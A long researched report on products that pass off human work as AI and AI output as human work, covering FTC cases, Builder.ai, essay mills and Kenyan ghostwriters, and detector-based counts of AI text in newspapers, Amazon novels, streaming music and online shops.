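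DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer, and had not employed lawyers to check the results. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. The alleged deception lay partly in the absence of human work, and customers might have been better served if a lawyer had secretly read their documents.

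The Cox case comes closest to a false origin claim. CMG Media Corporation, which does business as Cox Media Group, and two smaller marketing firms sold a service called "Active Listening". They allegedly told small businesses that an AI tool would pick up relevant conversations through people's smart devices and use them to target advertisements. The FTC alleges that the companies used no such tool, collected no voice data, and instead bought lists of email addresses from data brokers and resold them at a large markup. No person was secretly doing the work attributed to the AI tool. The FTC proposed orders in May 2026 and finalised them in August, with payments totalling $930,000.

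That money depended on the companies' agreement. Without it, DLA Piper explains, the FTC would have had to obtain a final order in its own proceedings and then sue in federal court, because the complaint alleged violations only of the FTC Act. A seller who expects this delay has less reason to fear being caught. The case also fits a pattern in AI-washing cases, since seven of the last eight that DLA Piper counted involved claims made to other businesses.

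### Builder.ai

Builder.ai, a London company that offered to build apps with little or no coding, announced in May 2025 that it would file for insolvency. Investors had once valued it at about $1.5 billion. News sites around the world then reported, probably wrongly, that its AI had really been 700 engineers in India. Many people still cite that story as the leading example of human work sold as AI.

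*Builder.ai did not "fake AI with 700 engineers"*, an article in the software newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, withdrew the newsletter's earlier report of that claim after interviews with former employees. They said about 15 engineers had built a working code generator that used the language models GPT and Claude. Builder.ai also had between 500 and 1,000 outside developers, in countries including India, Vietnam and Romania, who built apps for its customers. The company did not hide that people were involved. In 2021 it introduced its AI assistant, Natasha, as working with a "network of geeks". The Financial Times traced the claim about 700 engineers to a post on X by a self-described crypto enthusiast, which a finance writer with more than 500,000 LinkedIn followers then spread.

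The newsletter also argues that such a deception would have been impractical. A customer who typed a request and waited 10 to 30 minutes for an answer would soon suspect that a person was writing the code. Engineers told to answer within three minutes would have used an AI model to keep up, and by 2024 the company could have connected customers directly to the model. This argument is convincing for 2024, but less so for the years before language models could write useful code. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2019 that the company, then called Engineer.ai, had exaggerated how much of its app-building was automated. The former employees had an interest in defending their work because they feared that the story would damage their careers, but their accounts are still better evidence than an anonymous post.

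The serious allegations about Builder.ai's collapse concern its revenue. People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the company gave its auditor provisional accounts that cut its estimated 2024 revenue from $220 million to around $55 million, and its 2023 sales from $180 million to roughly $45 million. In *Builder.ai faked business with Indian firm VerSe to inflate sales, sources say*, Sun, Bergen and Purnell describe one way it may have inflated the figures. Builder.ai and VerSe, an Indian media company, allegedly billed each other for about the same amounts from 2021 to 2024, often without providing any services. Builder.ai collected nearly $60 million from VerSe in that time. A VerSe co-founder called the allegation "absolutely baseless and false". US prosecutors demanded financial records from Builder.ai.

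Financial fraud at an AI company is separate from passing off human work as AI, and either can happen without the other. Prosecutors sometimes blur the difference. When they charged the executives of another AI company in April 2026, they presented the case as a fraud enabled by AI, but Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026) points out that the charges were for sham transactions and falsified revenue. Anyone who counts such cases as human work sold as AI will overestimate how often regulators have found it.

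### Disputed accounts outside the courts

Amazon's Just Walk Out shops let customers take goods off the shelves and leave without stopping at a till, while cameras and sensors worked out the bill. In April 2024 The Information reported that Amazon employed about 1,000 people in India on the system, and that in 2022 they had reviewed about 700 of every 1,000 sales. Amazon called this inaccurate, saying that the workers mainly labelled video to improve the system and checked only a small minority of purchases, where the software's result was uncertain. The accounts could differ partly because they cover different years or use "review" differently. Workers who decide what goes on a receipt are doing work credited to the AI, whereas labelling video after the shopper has the receipt only trains it. No court has examined the records that would show how often each happened.

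In January 2024 the hosts of the comedy podcast Dudesy released an hour-long special in which an imitation of the late comedian George Carlin told new jokes. They presented it as the work of an AI that had studied Carlin's material, which made for better publicity than a human-written script. After Carlin's estate sued, a spokesperson for one of the hosts, Will Sasso, said that the other host, Chad Kultgen, had written the whole script. The case settled before a court could decide who wrote it. The spokesperson's account may well be true, but it was also convenient, because the estate's complaint included the alleged use of Carlin's copyrighted work to train an AI.

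Workers sometimes don't know whether they are posing as AI. Michael Geoffrey Asia, a data worker in Kenya, has written that he held intimate conversations with strangers under invented identities and came to suspect that his job was either to impersonate an AI companion or to train one. Such testimony can show that a person wrote the replies, but workers don't see the advertisement that brought the customer in, so proving that the customer expected a machine requires the company's marketing.

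Robots raise the same problem. At a Tesla event in October 2024, people remotely controlled some of what the company's Optimus robots did as they served drinks and chatted with guests. Tesla did not make this clear to everyone who watched, though one robot told a guest that a human was assisting. The robot maker 1X tells buyers of its household robot Neo that a remote operator can take over tasks it hasn't learned. Using human operators deceives buyers only if the company lets them believe the robot is acting alone.

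### How far the records reach

Nate's messages and Presto's internal discussions give a dated figure for the share of orders that people handled, and they identify who knew. No test of the product could supply this evidence. Payrolls are a useful check on such figures, because a company that relies on hidden workers needs more of them as its orders grow. Logs can show whether a person acted before the customer received a result or only afterwards, which is the point in dispute over Just Walk Out.

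These records are very weak evidence of how common the practice is, because investigators don't choose companies at random. Doubts about Nate became public through a news report, and the company had already closed when the government brought charges. A start-up that used hidden workers for a year and then automated their jobs would probably never appear in a complaint, so failures are overrepresented among the known cases. Companies that raised money from investors in the United States are overrepresented too.

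Growth in the number of cases is hard to interpret for similar reasons. Cornerstone Research, a consultancy cited by Quinn Emanuel, counted seven AI-related class actions by US shareholders in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 16 in 2025. False claims may have increased in those years, but more companies were also making claims about AI, and more lawyers were looking for false ones. Estimating how many companies sell human work as AI would require inspecting payrolls and logs at a random sample of companies that claim to have automated their service.

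## Fieldwork and market data on essay-selling services

Researchers and reporters have studied essay mills mainly by interviewing writers, buying essays under false names and estimating website traffic. Their work gives a fairly full picture of the trade before ChatGPT, but there is much less evidence on how often sellers now pass off AI text as a ghostwriter's work.

### The website, the account and the writer

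A student orders an essay by filling in a form. *Contract cheating in UK higher education* (Medway, Roper and Gillooly, 2018) examined five essay mills. Their prices rose with the essay's length, the level of the degree and the grade the student wanted, and fell if the student could wait longer. All five sites promised work free of plagiarism, and two offered a refund if the essay missed the grade ordered.

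The site passes the order to a writer whom the student never meets. According to the BBC report from Nairobi, published before England banned essay mills in 2022, many sites operate from the United States and Eastern Europe and keep as much as half the fee. The writer may have to share the rest, because some sites make applicants pass academic tests to open an account, and people with accounts subcontract work to people without them. David, a Kenyan student, wrote around 360 essays in two years for an account holder, at 250 shillings (£1.65) a page.

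Most of the writers' profile photographs on these sites showed white faces, and the BBC found that the pictures tended to be fake. The Guardian's *Inside the world of Kenya's 'shadow scholars'* (2025) reports that, according to writers, white names and photographs help convince customers that they can do the work. Although a person still wrote the essays, these profiles show that sellers could misdescribe who that person was for years without most customers noticing.

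Even genuine five-star reviews could describe someone else's work, because writers bought and sold accounts that had good reviews. Kennedy, a former teacher who ran a team of writers, told the BBC of buying more than ten accounts, some for as much as 500,000 shillings (£3,300). Someone who has paid that much for an account has a reason to protect its rating, but the rating depends on punctuality and grades, not on who or what wrote the essays.

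### Three test purchases

Medway and colleagues posed as Ryan, a 21-year-old management student, and ordered a 2,000-word essay on branding from each of three sellers. They asked ten academics who taught the subject to mark what arrived. In British universities, a mark of 60 to 69 is a 2:1 and 70 or more is a first.

| Grade ordered | Price | Delivery | Average mark | Markers who gave at least the grade ordered |
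|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | £250 | Two days early | 60.3 | 7 of 10 |
| First | £170 | Never | – | – |
| First | £370.50 | Nine days early | 59.5 | 2 of 10 |

The markers disagreed widely, giving the £250 essay marks from 40 to 75 and the £370.50 one from 50 to 85. A student who orders a first and gets 58 therefore can't tell whether the essay was poor or the marker was strict. This uncertainty helps sellers, since a mediocre essay will satisfy some customers by luck.

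The more expensive essay came with a report that put its similarity to existing texts at 6 per cent. Medway and colleagues ran it through Turnitin, the software many universities use to find copied passages, and got 14 per cent. Such figures depend on which texts the software searches, so the seller may not have forged the report. Neither figure would have raised suspicion at the researchers' universities.

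At David's rate, a writer would earn about £13 for 2,000 words (roughly eight double-spaced pages), or about 5 per cent of the price of the £250 essay. The two figures come from different sellers and years, so they don't show how any single fee was divided, but they suggest that the writer may receive very little of the price.

Buying essays is the only one of these methods that tests what customers receive. Three orders are far too few to show how often sellers fail to deliver, though, and a buyer can't tell from an essay who wrote it. One of the five sites claimed to use only British writers, but Medway and colleagues did not try to find out who had written the essays they bought. In 2018 they had no reason to ask whether a person had written them.

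### Kenya's writers before ChatGPT

Kingori (2021), in *Kenya’s “Fake Essay” Writers and the Light they Shine*, draws on interviews held in Nairobi in 2019. One writer, Philippa, had a master's degree in public health from a British university. She wrote nursing assignments for students and worried about the patients those students would one day treat. The writers objected to the phrase "fake essays" because their knowledge and work were real. George, another writer, preferred "intellectual surrogates". The writers could not mention this work when they applied for other jobs, so years of it added nothing to their official careers.

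*The White-Collar Hustle* (Walker, 2019) studied 27 current and former writers, partly through interviews on WhatsApp. Most did the work part-time while studying, as a stopgap when they had no other job, or to supplement their wages. The work was easy to find. A search of one Kenyan newspaper's online classifieds in June 2016 returned 591 listings for "academic writing", the local name for the trade. An advertisement on another site offered experienced writers at least 500 shillings a page, twice what David earned as a subcontractor.

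Interviews are the best source on how writers got work and what they thought of it, but a poor guide to the size of the trade, because nobody has a list of writers to sample from. Kingori gives a "conservative" estimate of more than 40,000 writers, citing sources that include a Kenyan news report and a conference paper, both from 2019. Bundi Teresios, who co-wrote the paper, may be the Teresios Bundi who later described running an essay business in Nairobi. Also in 2019, Walker cited an estimate of 20,000 for the whole of Kenya.

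Walker also counted registered Kenyan freelancers who specialised in academic writing. In March 2019, there were 2,671 on Upwork and 2,790 on its rival Freelancer.com. Some people were probably on both lists, and the counts would have missed anyone who, like David, worked through another person's account. A total in the tens of thousands is plausible, but the evidence for the often-quoted figure of 40,000 is much weaker than its repetition suggests. The Guardian was still using that figure in September 2025 for the number of ghostwriters working in Nairobi, though many of them had probably lost most of their orders by then.

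### What changed after 2022

In 2026 the New York Times reported from Nairobi on the essay-writing industry, in an article summarised by The Next Web. One writer, Teresios Bundi, spent three hours on a first essay, two pages on the health benefits of a fruit, and earned $7. Bundi later rented a house near a university, filled it with desks and mattresses, hired students to write there, and charged $40 to $70 a paper. Researchers had estimated that the city had 40,000 or more essay writers at the peak early in the decade. By 2026 the industry had shrunk to almost nothing, and Bundi had left it for a job with a German government development organisation.

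Other writers describe the same decline. Benjamin Ngugi, who had more than six years in the trade, told the Kenyan newspaper People Daily that work had become very hard to get without long-standing clients (*Kenya’s academic writers scramble as AI takes jobs*). But one writer in the New York Times report, who drafts essays with AI and then rewrites them by hand, said business was as good as ever.

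Figures for website visits also point to falling demand. *Contract Cheating Websites In Spain (2019–2024)*, by Comas Forgas, Vallespir Adillón and colleagues, tracked 44 Spanish sites. Visits from unpaid search results surged during the pandemic, probably because more assessment was remote, and declined from 2023 as AI tools spread. An overlapping analysis of 63 sites, *Contract Cheating Websites in Spain* (2025), reports a significant increase between 2021 and 2023. The two results are compatible if visits peaked around the start of 2023.

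The timing fits the theory that students switched to ChatGPT, but it doesn't prove it. Universities were also bringing back in-person exams, which would have reduced demand for essays even without chatbots. Visits don't measure sales, either. A site can lose half its visitors and keep most of its income if the people who leave were only browsing, and Comas Forgas and colleagues found that the smaller number of visitors who came through paid advertisements were more engaged. Many orders may also bypass the website. In a separate audit of 40 Spanish-language sites, *Commercialising academic dishonesty* (Comas-Forgas, Pavlakis and Álvarez-García, 2025) found that 34 used WhatsApp as a main way to talk to customers.

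Turnitin's *How essay mills make it easy to buy an essay* argues that AI has helped the mills expand and attract more customers, partly through services that "humanize" AI text. This claim conflicts with the Spanish traffic figures. Turnitin sells protection against essay mills, as well as AI detection to universities, so it has an interest in describing the mills as a growing threat.

It doesn't necessarily conflict with the accounts from Nairobi. If an essay mill replaces its writers with AI, the writers lose their orders even if the mill sells as many essays as before. Interviews with writers therefore can't show whether students stopped buying essays or sellers stopped paying people to write them. The difference matters here because only in the second case might students be paying for human work and getting AI text. The mills' records of orders and payments to writers would show which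 happened, but neither the interviews nor the traffic studies include them.

### Sellers that advertise AI and sellers that promise none

Some essay sellers are open about using AI. Gaumann and Veale's *AI providers as criminal essay mills?* describes those they found in October 2023 through search engines and the advertisement archives that EU law requires large platforms to keep. EssayAid offered an essay "in 24 hours with the power of AI". AITaskWizard charged $3.99 a month and recommended itself for A-level and GCSE students, who are mostly between 14 and 18. Sourcely found references to add to text that a student had already generated, so that the essay would appear to be based on reading.

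Customers of a site like EssayAid know that AI is doing the writing. But Gaumann and Veale also warned that essay mills might pass off AI-generated essays as written by people. They did not report a case, and were unlikely to find one by studying advertisements, because a seller who hides its use of AI won't advertise it.

Other sellers promise that they use no AI. SYA, an essay-writing company, announced a policy of "no AI involvement, no exceptions" and said that a significant number of cheap rivals had quietly switched to automated writing. That claim may be true, but SYA profits if students believe it. On its help page *How can I ensure the received work is free from AI-generated content*, another service offers customers AI-detector reports on request but warns that no detector is completely accurate.

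Nobody appears to have counted how many sellers promise that a person does the writing. The audit by Comas-Forgas and colleagues covered 643 search advertisements and the 40 websites from March 2024 to April 2025, well after ChatGPT's release. It found guarantees of originality on 33 sites and of confidentiality on 37, but had no category for guarantees of human writing. A promise of "100% original" work doesn't rule out AI, since an AI-generated essay can be original in the sense that nobody has published it before.

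No researcher appears to have bought a batch of essays sold with a "no AI" or "100% human-written" guarantee and tested them, so the rate of fraud is unknown. A single purchase that turned out to be AI text would show that such fraud happens, but not how common it is.

Researchers could feasibly run a proper test by buying one essay from each of 30 sellers, which would cost about £7,500 at £250 an essay. If a good detector flagged ten as AI-written, at least some of the guarantees would almost certainly be false, because the best detectors rarely flag human writing. Finding no AI text would be weaker evidence, since even with a perfect detector that result would be compatible with a fraud rate of up to about 10 per cent, and real detectors can miss most humanised text. The researchers could also ask each seller for the document's editing history or a call with the writer.

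An essay mill could promise human work in good faith and deliver AI text, because it may not know how its writers produce their essays. A writer who gets $7 for three hours' work could generate a draft in minutes and take on many more orders. The mill gains nothing directly from this if it pays the writer the same amount per order as before. Subcontracting makes checking even harder, because the mill may not know who is writing.

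### How detectors create a market for human writing

A student who only wants a passable essay can now get one from a chatbot for free. An MIT committee found in August 2026 that AI could answer almost any written assignment in the university's undergraduate curriculum, according to The Next Web. Anyone who still pays a human writer therefore probably does so at least partly to avoid getting caught.

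Suppose, hypothetically, that a student would pay £5,000 to avoid a misconduct finding and thinks a plain AI essay has a 20 per cent chance of leading to one. If detectors never flag human-written essays, a human-written essay is worth up to £1,000 more to the student than the AI one. If humanising the AI essay cuts that chance to 2 per cent, the human-written essay is worth only £100 more, and £250 for a ghostwriter looks like a bad deal. Detectors therefore raise what students will pay for human work, and humanising lowers it.

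Students can pay software companies or people to humanise AI-generated text. Gaumann and Veale found that one software company, Phrasly, published advice on getting past Turnitin and offered a refund if a detector caught its text. Thomas Lancaster, an expert on contract cheating at Imperial College London, told The Guardian he had heard of students who generate a first draft and then hire a writer to check it and rewrite it to evade detectors. Ghostwriters who do this still sell human labour, but much less of it per essay. In *How AI to human rewriter services are challenging academic integrity*, an article for Turnitin, Marks argues that such rewriting is harder to detect than the output of paraphrasing software. That is plausible, since a person can change the structure and ideas as well as the words, but the article also recommends more advanced detection software, which Turnitin sells.

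Students also pay to see their detection score before their teachers do. Moorhouse and Jia (2026), in *Universities must help shut down the illicit AI detection economy*, describe sellers on popular e-commerce sites who run drafts through the same restricted software that universities use. A report costs a few dollars, and students can also buy in bulk or subscribe monthly. Many sellers raise their prices when essays are due. Some students revise and resubmit the same essay until the score looks safe. How the sellers get access to the software is unclear.

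Buying a report can itself get a student into trouble. If the software stores the draft, the final essay will match it when the student hands it in, and the university may conclude that the student copied it. Sellers promise this won't happen, but comments from angry customers suggest it has.

Moorhouse and Jia teach in Hong Kong and base their account on advertisements, customers' comments, and conversations with students and colleagues. This is good evidence that the market exists, but it can't show how many students use it. Even the number of customers wouldn't show how many students cheat, because honest students buy reports too. They have heard about false accusations, and some universities set a score above which disciplinary action may follow. A student who wrote every word may pay a few dollars for reassurance and then make the prose worse to lower the score. Moorhouse and Jia report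 that students share prompts for adding grammatical mistakes on purpose.

Essay sellers offer detector reports as evidence that a person wrote an essay. A report shows only that one version of a text got a certain score from one detector on one day, and a seller who has tried several detectors can show the customer the best result. Still, if the essay gets past the university's own detector, a student who cares only about passing has little reason to mind whether a person wrote it. The false claim starts to harm the student if the university changes its software or a teacher notices an invented reference.

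### Why cheated students rarely complain

A student who complains about a bought essay has to admit to buying it. Medway and colleagues point out that shame or a lack of legal rights can stop customers in such markets from complaining about poor work or failed deliveries. They recovered the £170 for their missing essay through their credit card, but non-delivery is easy to prove. A student who suspected that AI had written an essay would have to convince the bank of this, probably with no stronger evidence than a detector score.

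The contract usually favours the seller. In the audit by Comas-Forgas and colleagues, 33 of the 40 Spanish-language sites disclaimed responsibility for how customers used the work. Of the 28 sites with a refund policy, some paid only on vague conditions. When Ryan asked in a live chat whether it was all right to hand the essay in, two of the five British sellers said yes, while three warned that passing it off as one's own was unethical. Such a warning lets a seller answer a complaint by saying that the student was never supposed to submit the work.

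The seller also knows things that could get the student expelled. Some students gave Bundi their university logins, and Kennedy's team sat online exams as the customer. Gaumann and Veale note that firms have occasionally blackmailed students by threatening to report them, and expect this risk to push students towards using AI directly. Marks describes many essay mills as organised criminal enterprises, but gives no figure for how many students face extortion. Blackmail, like fraud, is hard to count because victims who report it expose themselves. Claiming a refund can also be dangerous, because a student whose essay was caught by a detector may have to send the seller proof of the accusation, which is also proof of the cheating.

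Customers complain where they can stay anonymous. Bad reviews can get a ghostwriter removed from a platform, according to The Guardian, and the comments that Moorhouse and Jia read came from people who blamed a detector seller for plagiarism accusations. These complaints are about failures that customers noticed, which would not include an AI-written essay that got a decent mark.

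## Measurements and investigations of AI work sold as human in publishing, music, retail and paid research

News articles, novels and songs are published, unlike bought essays, so researchers can collect thousands of them and run a detector on each. The counts are good evidence of how much AI work is on the market but weaker evidence of lying, because most sellers never said how they made the work. The clearest false statements come from a few cases in which reporters looked for an author, a band member or a shopkeeper and found that the person didn't exist.

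### AI text in American newspapers

The largest count for news is *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*. It covers 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between mid-June and mid-September 2025. Pangram classified about 5 per cent of them as AI-generated and 4 per cent as a mixture of AI and human text. The share of articles flagged was 1.7 per cent at newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3 per cent at smaller ones. It was 8 per cent for articles in English and 31 per cent for those in other languages, mostly Spanish.

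Few of these flags are likely to be mistakes. Some of the paper's authors work for Pangram, but when the team tested the detector on 5,029 opinion articles published before ChatGPT, it flagged only five. At that rate, about 170 of the 17,059 flags on news articles would be wrong. The real number could be somewhat higher, because the opinion articles came from three national newspapers and local reporting may be written differently.

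The researchers then checked 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that only seven disclosed any AI use. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI, 12 allowed its use and two prohibited it.

A newspaper with no AI policy that runs AI text under a reporter's name has made no explicit statement about AI, even if most readers assume the reporter wrote every word. An AI-written article contradicts a newspaper's public policy if the policy prohibits AI, or if it requires reporters to disclose AI use and the article has no disclosure. If only those contradictions count as misleading readers, at most 14 of the 200 newspapers did so, and even they may have been victims of a writer who broke the rules. If silence also counts as deception, the figure from the same 200 articles is close to 97 per cent.

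A detector analyzes only the text, so it can't determine which standard to use. It also can't show whether the reporter told the editor, or whether AI wrote the article or just reworked a human draft. One reporter in the sample seems to have used AI to update their own articles from years earlier. In another case, Pangram correctly classified an article as human-written, but it contained an AI-generated quotation that the person quoted had probably given the reporter.

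It is hard to say what opinion pages tell readers about who wrote an article. In the three national newspapers, Pangram flagged 4.6 per cent of opinion articles for AI use, compared with 0.7 per cent of news articles. Regular columnists hardly ever used AI. Guest contributors such as politicians and executives used it much more, but many of them would previously have had an assistant write the article, so readers were already wrong about who wrote it.

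Publishers gain from AI text mainly by saving on wages, while readers can lose accuracy as well as human authorship. The researchers checked articles by hand and found at least one invented claim, such as a made-up quotation, in 41 of 100 AI-generated articles and 5 of 100 human ones.

### Writers who did not exist

In November 2023 the news site Futurism reported that Sports Illustrated had published product reviews by invented people. One supposed reviewer, Drew Ortiz, had a biography describing his love of the outdoors and a portrait that was for sale on a website of AI-generated faces. The magazine's publisher, The Arena Group, said that a contractor, AdVon Commerce, had supplied the reviews and assured it that humans wrote them under pen names. Futurism's unnamed sources said that AI had generated some of the text.

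The use of AI in the reviews is disputed, but the claim about their authors was false either way. A pen name hides who wrote something, but adding a face and a life story also tells the reader that a particular person tested the product. Reviews of this kind usually earn a commission when a reader follows a link and buys, so a contractor gains by producing as many as possible. The magazine receives a share of the money for the use of its name. The Arena Group removed the reviews and ended the contract.

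Articles under the name "Margaux Blanchard" fooled editors as well as readers. In August 2025 the trade publication Press Gazette reported that at least six publications had removed articles under that name. Wired published one about couples who married inside video games, which quoted a wedding officiant whom nobody could later trace. Business Insider published two first-person essays, including one about having a first child at 45. A magazine buys an essay like that mostly for the writer's experience, which makes a false claim of human authorship especially serious.

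Ordinary checks exposed Blanchard. Jacob Furedi, the editor of a new magazine, became suspicious of a proposed article about Gravemont, a Colorado town that does not exist. Wired became suspicious when Blanchard could not supply the details its payment system required. An editor there ran the article through two AI detectors, and both classified it as probably written by a human. Business Insider later removed about 40 essays published under several suspect names. The person behind the name could have earned only ordinary freelance fees, which suggests that such fees are enough of an incentive if an article takes minutes to write.

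### Novels on Amazon

Self-published novels don't need an editor's approval. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, ran Pangram on the full text of 14,419 randomly selected genre novels, such as romances and thrillers, released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. They matched each one with its daily sales. None of the books disclosed whether it contained AI text. The table covers pre-orders and the first 90 days of sales.

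| Share of the text flagged | Share of books | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

In Pangram's own tests, this version wrongly flagged 0.04 per cent of human texts and missed 0.14 per cent of AI ones. If the detector splits a human-written novel into 200 passages, and each has an independent 0.04 per cent chance of a false flag, there is an 8 per cent chance of at least one. Some books in the middle row may therefore contain no AI text. The bottom row is more reliable, because random errors are very unlikely to flag a quarter of a novel's passages.

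The score also counts AI-assisted passages the same as AI-generated ones, so a book could end up in the bottom row if its author wrote every scene and then had a chatbot polish the prose. Successfully humanising AI text would move a book into the top row.

Novels in the bottom row make up a smaller share of sales than of titles, but their share of sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. The most successful one brought in $643,000 in a year. Eight books under a single author's name brought in $1.7 million. These dollar figures are what customers paid, and Amazon keeps part of the price whoever wrote the book.

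Reimers and Waldfogel's *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026) found that more than half of the books released in 2025 contained AI text. That is well above the 37 per cent with any flagged text in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, mainly because that study left out books with practically no sales, and AI books are especially common among those. An earlier version of the Reimers and Waldfogel paper, quoted in Conversable Economist's *How is AI affecting the quantity and quality of new books* (2026), put the 2025 share above 60 per cent, so the estimate is not yet settled.

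Figures in NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026) suggest that AI books have added to human ones rather than replacing them. Monthly e-book releases on Amazon rose from about 100,000 in 2020–22 to over 300,000 in late 2025. If 60 per cent of the late-2025 releases contain AI text, about 120,000 a month don't, slightly more than the total in 2020–22.

Human authors may still be earning less. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that revenue per book fell between 2023 and 2025 in seven of eight genres, even among novels with no AI text. The exception was fantasy and horror, where AI text arrived last and revenue rose by 35 per cent. This pattern looks like Akerlof's market for lemons, but cheap, honestly labelled novels could also have lowered revenue per book by dividing readers' spending among more titles. The researchers suggest that not disclosing AI use may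 give AI books an advantage, but say they don't have the data to test this.

### Pen names and silence

Coral Hart, the best-known producer of AI novels, talks openly to reporters about using AI but advises authors not to tell readers. Hart, a South African writer who uses a pseudonym even in interviews, published more than 370 books in 20 months, according to The Straits Times' *370 books in 20 months* (2026). She plans the characters and the plot, AI writes the drafts, and a human proofreader looks for mistakes and "AI tells". Wilkins (2026), in *Author Says the Hundreds of Full-Length Romance Novels She Publishes Every Year*, reports that the books appear under more than ten other pen names.

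Hart claims to have sold more than a million books and earned more than $1 million, which would be about $2,700 per title. Those figures are hard to reconcile with a February 2026 report that over 200 of Hart's novels had sold roughly 50,000 copies in a year. The million-book total may include subscription borrowing or books from earlier in Hart's career.

Romance authors have long used pen names, so using one is not in itself a false claim about AI. Removing signs of AI writing from the text is harder to defend, because the purpose is presumably to stop readers from noticing them. Amazon requires authors to tell it when they use AI, according to *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026), an article by Entangled Text, which sells AI writing software. An author who falsely denies using AI has therefore lied to Amazon, regardless of what readers are told. When authors do report it, Amazon knows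 about AI use that customers can't see.

Some readers infer that a book is AI-generated from its author rather than its prose. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* analysed 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers, collected in early 2026. Reviewers suspected AI authorship in 4.4 per cent of them. The rate was 35 per cent for books about generative AI, but that is only 13 of 37 reviews, and the topic may have prompted the suspicion. Gardening books came second at 5.7 per cent, with complaints about AI pictures and authors who seemed not to exist. A book's average rating can hide these suspicions. The book that attracted the most suspicion averaged 4.1 stars, although half of its critical reviews mentioned AI.

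### *Shy Girl*

Mia Ballard self-published the horror novel *Shy Girl* in February 2025. Hachette, one of the largest publishers, released it in Britain and planned an American edition for May 2026. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Hachette cancelled the American edition in March, a day after the New York Times showed the publisher evidence of AI use. Hachette also withdrew the British edition, which had sold about 1,800 copies. Pangram's makers estimated that AI had generated about 78 per cent of the text, according to 凤凰网's *AI写作指控席卷出版业* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report in Wired.

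Ballard denies using AI and says that someone who edited the self-published version used it. Ballard has also spoken of taking legal action. The A.V. Club's *Hachette yanks horror novel Shy Girl from shelves* quotes Ballard as saying "my name is ruined for something I didn't even personally do".

The 78 per cent figure can't show whether this is true. Karr and colleagues found that Pangram often flags human text that AI has polished, so a heavily AI-edited novel might well score about the same as one that AI drafted. Dated versions of Ballard's manuscript from before the edit would be much better evidence. Hachette requires its authors to disclose AI use, so failing to disclose it is more serious here than on Amazon, but an author who didn't know about the editor's AI use could not have disclosed it. Publishers Weekly's *While AI discourse rages, publishing has more questions than answers*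 (2026) quotes a commentator who accused Hachette of throwing Ballard "under the bus".

Other accused authors have offered records of their work. Kathryn O'Connor Mertens denied using AI to write the novel *Wild Horse Country* and cited drafts, handwritten notes and research, according to The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*. These disputes are poor evidence of how often authors lie, because they involve books that attracted attention and because false accusations make the news as well as true ones.

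### Streaming music

Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in October 2026, more than half of all new music on peak days, according to the company announcement *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). But AI tracks accounted for only 1 to 3 per cent of streams, and Deezer judged up to 85 per cent of those streams in 2025 to be fraudulent.

In stream fraud, software plays tracks repeatedly to collect royalties. The uploader deceives the streaming service about the audience, and the listed artist hardly matters because nobody is listening. AI can supply thousands of tracks, which lets fraudsters spread the plays so that no track gets a suspicious number. If the fraud succeeds, other musicians earn less because they are paid from the same pool. Deezer says it withholds royalties for the fraudulent streams it detects. PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni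 kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket* reported that in July 2026 Deezer also began deleting AI tracks that fraudsters had used and AI tracks that nobody had played for six months.

If 85 per cent of AI streams are fraudulent, real people listening to AI music account for only about 0.15 to 0.45 per cent of all streams. A false claim that a human made the music could fool listeners only in these streams, and their share of all streams is far smaller than AI music's share of uploads.

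Deezer reports that of 53,000 people who joined from other services in October 2026, 57 per cent already had at least one AI track in their playlists. It compares this with an Ipsos survey in which 74 per cent of streaming users thought they had none. These were different groups of people, so the figures don't show how many were mistaken. A small share of AI music could also produce the 57 per cent figure. If everyone had 500 songs and each song had an independent 0.17 per cent chance of being AI-generated, 57 per cent of people would have at least one AI track. Some listeners may also have known the track was AI-generated when they added it.

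All these numbers rely on Deezer's own detector, which it also sells to other companies. Its chief executive told the French broadcaster RTL that the service filters out 99.9 per cent of AI music (*90.000 chansons générées par IA chaque jour*, 2026). That figure doesn't measure how many human tracks the detector wrongly flags. If it flagged 1 per cent of them on a day when human and AI uploads were equal, it would add roughly 900 tracks to the daily count. That is too few to change the overall finding, though it would matter a lot to the musicians affected.

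The Velvet Sundown falsely presented itself to listeners as a human rock band. It appeared on Spotify in June 2025 and had more than a million monthly listeners within weeks. Its profile named four members, but reporters could find no trace of them. An account on X denied that the band used AI. The man behind the account, who called himself Andrew Frelon, then told Rolling Stone that the band had used the music generator Suno. He later admitted that he had nothing to do with the band. In July the Spotify profile changed to describe a "synthetic music project" with human creative direction.

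The most quoted denial was therefore a hoax by someone unconnected to the band, and the band's own false statement was its list of members. A profile with only a name and a picture of a sunset would have contained nothing false. The deception also brought publicity, and people kept listening after it was exposed, some surely out of curiosity. The band also earned royalties on those streams, and Spotify got the traffic.

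### Shops, handmade goods and customer reviews

Some online shops use AI to invent their owners. In 2025 the BBC reported on shops that posed as small British family businesses. One, C'est La Vie, claimed that a couple called Eileen and Patrick had been selling jewellery in Birmingham for 29 years, and showed what appeared to be AI-generated pictures of them. Its returns address was in China. Factories presumably made the jewellery, which the seller sold at a craftsman's price. AI replaced the photographs rather than the craft, since the seller would once have needed a real couple to pose for them, or at least a stolen picture that a customer could trace.

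On craft marketplaces, the claim that a human made something is often vaguer. When Etsy introduced new labels in July 2024, it put pictures generated from a seller's own prompts under "designed by" and told sellers to disclose the use of AI in the description. A buyer who sees only the label could easily think the seller drew the picture, and Etsy earns a fee on the sale whether or not the buyer makes that mistake.

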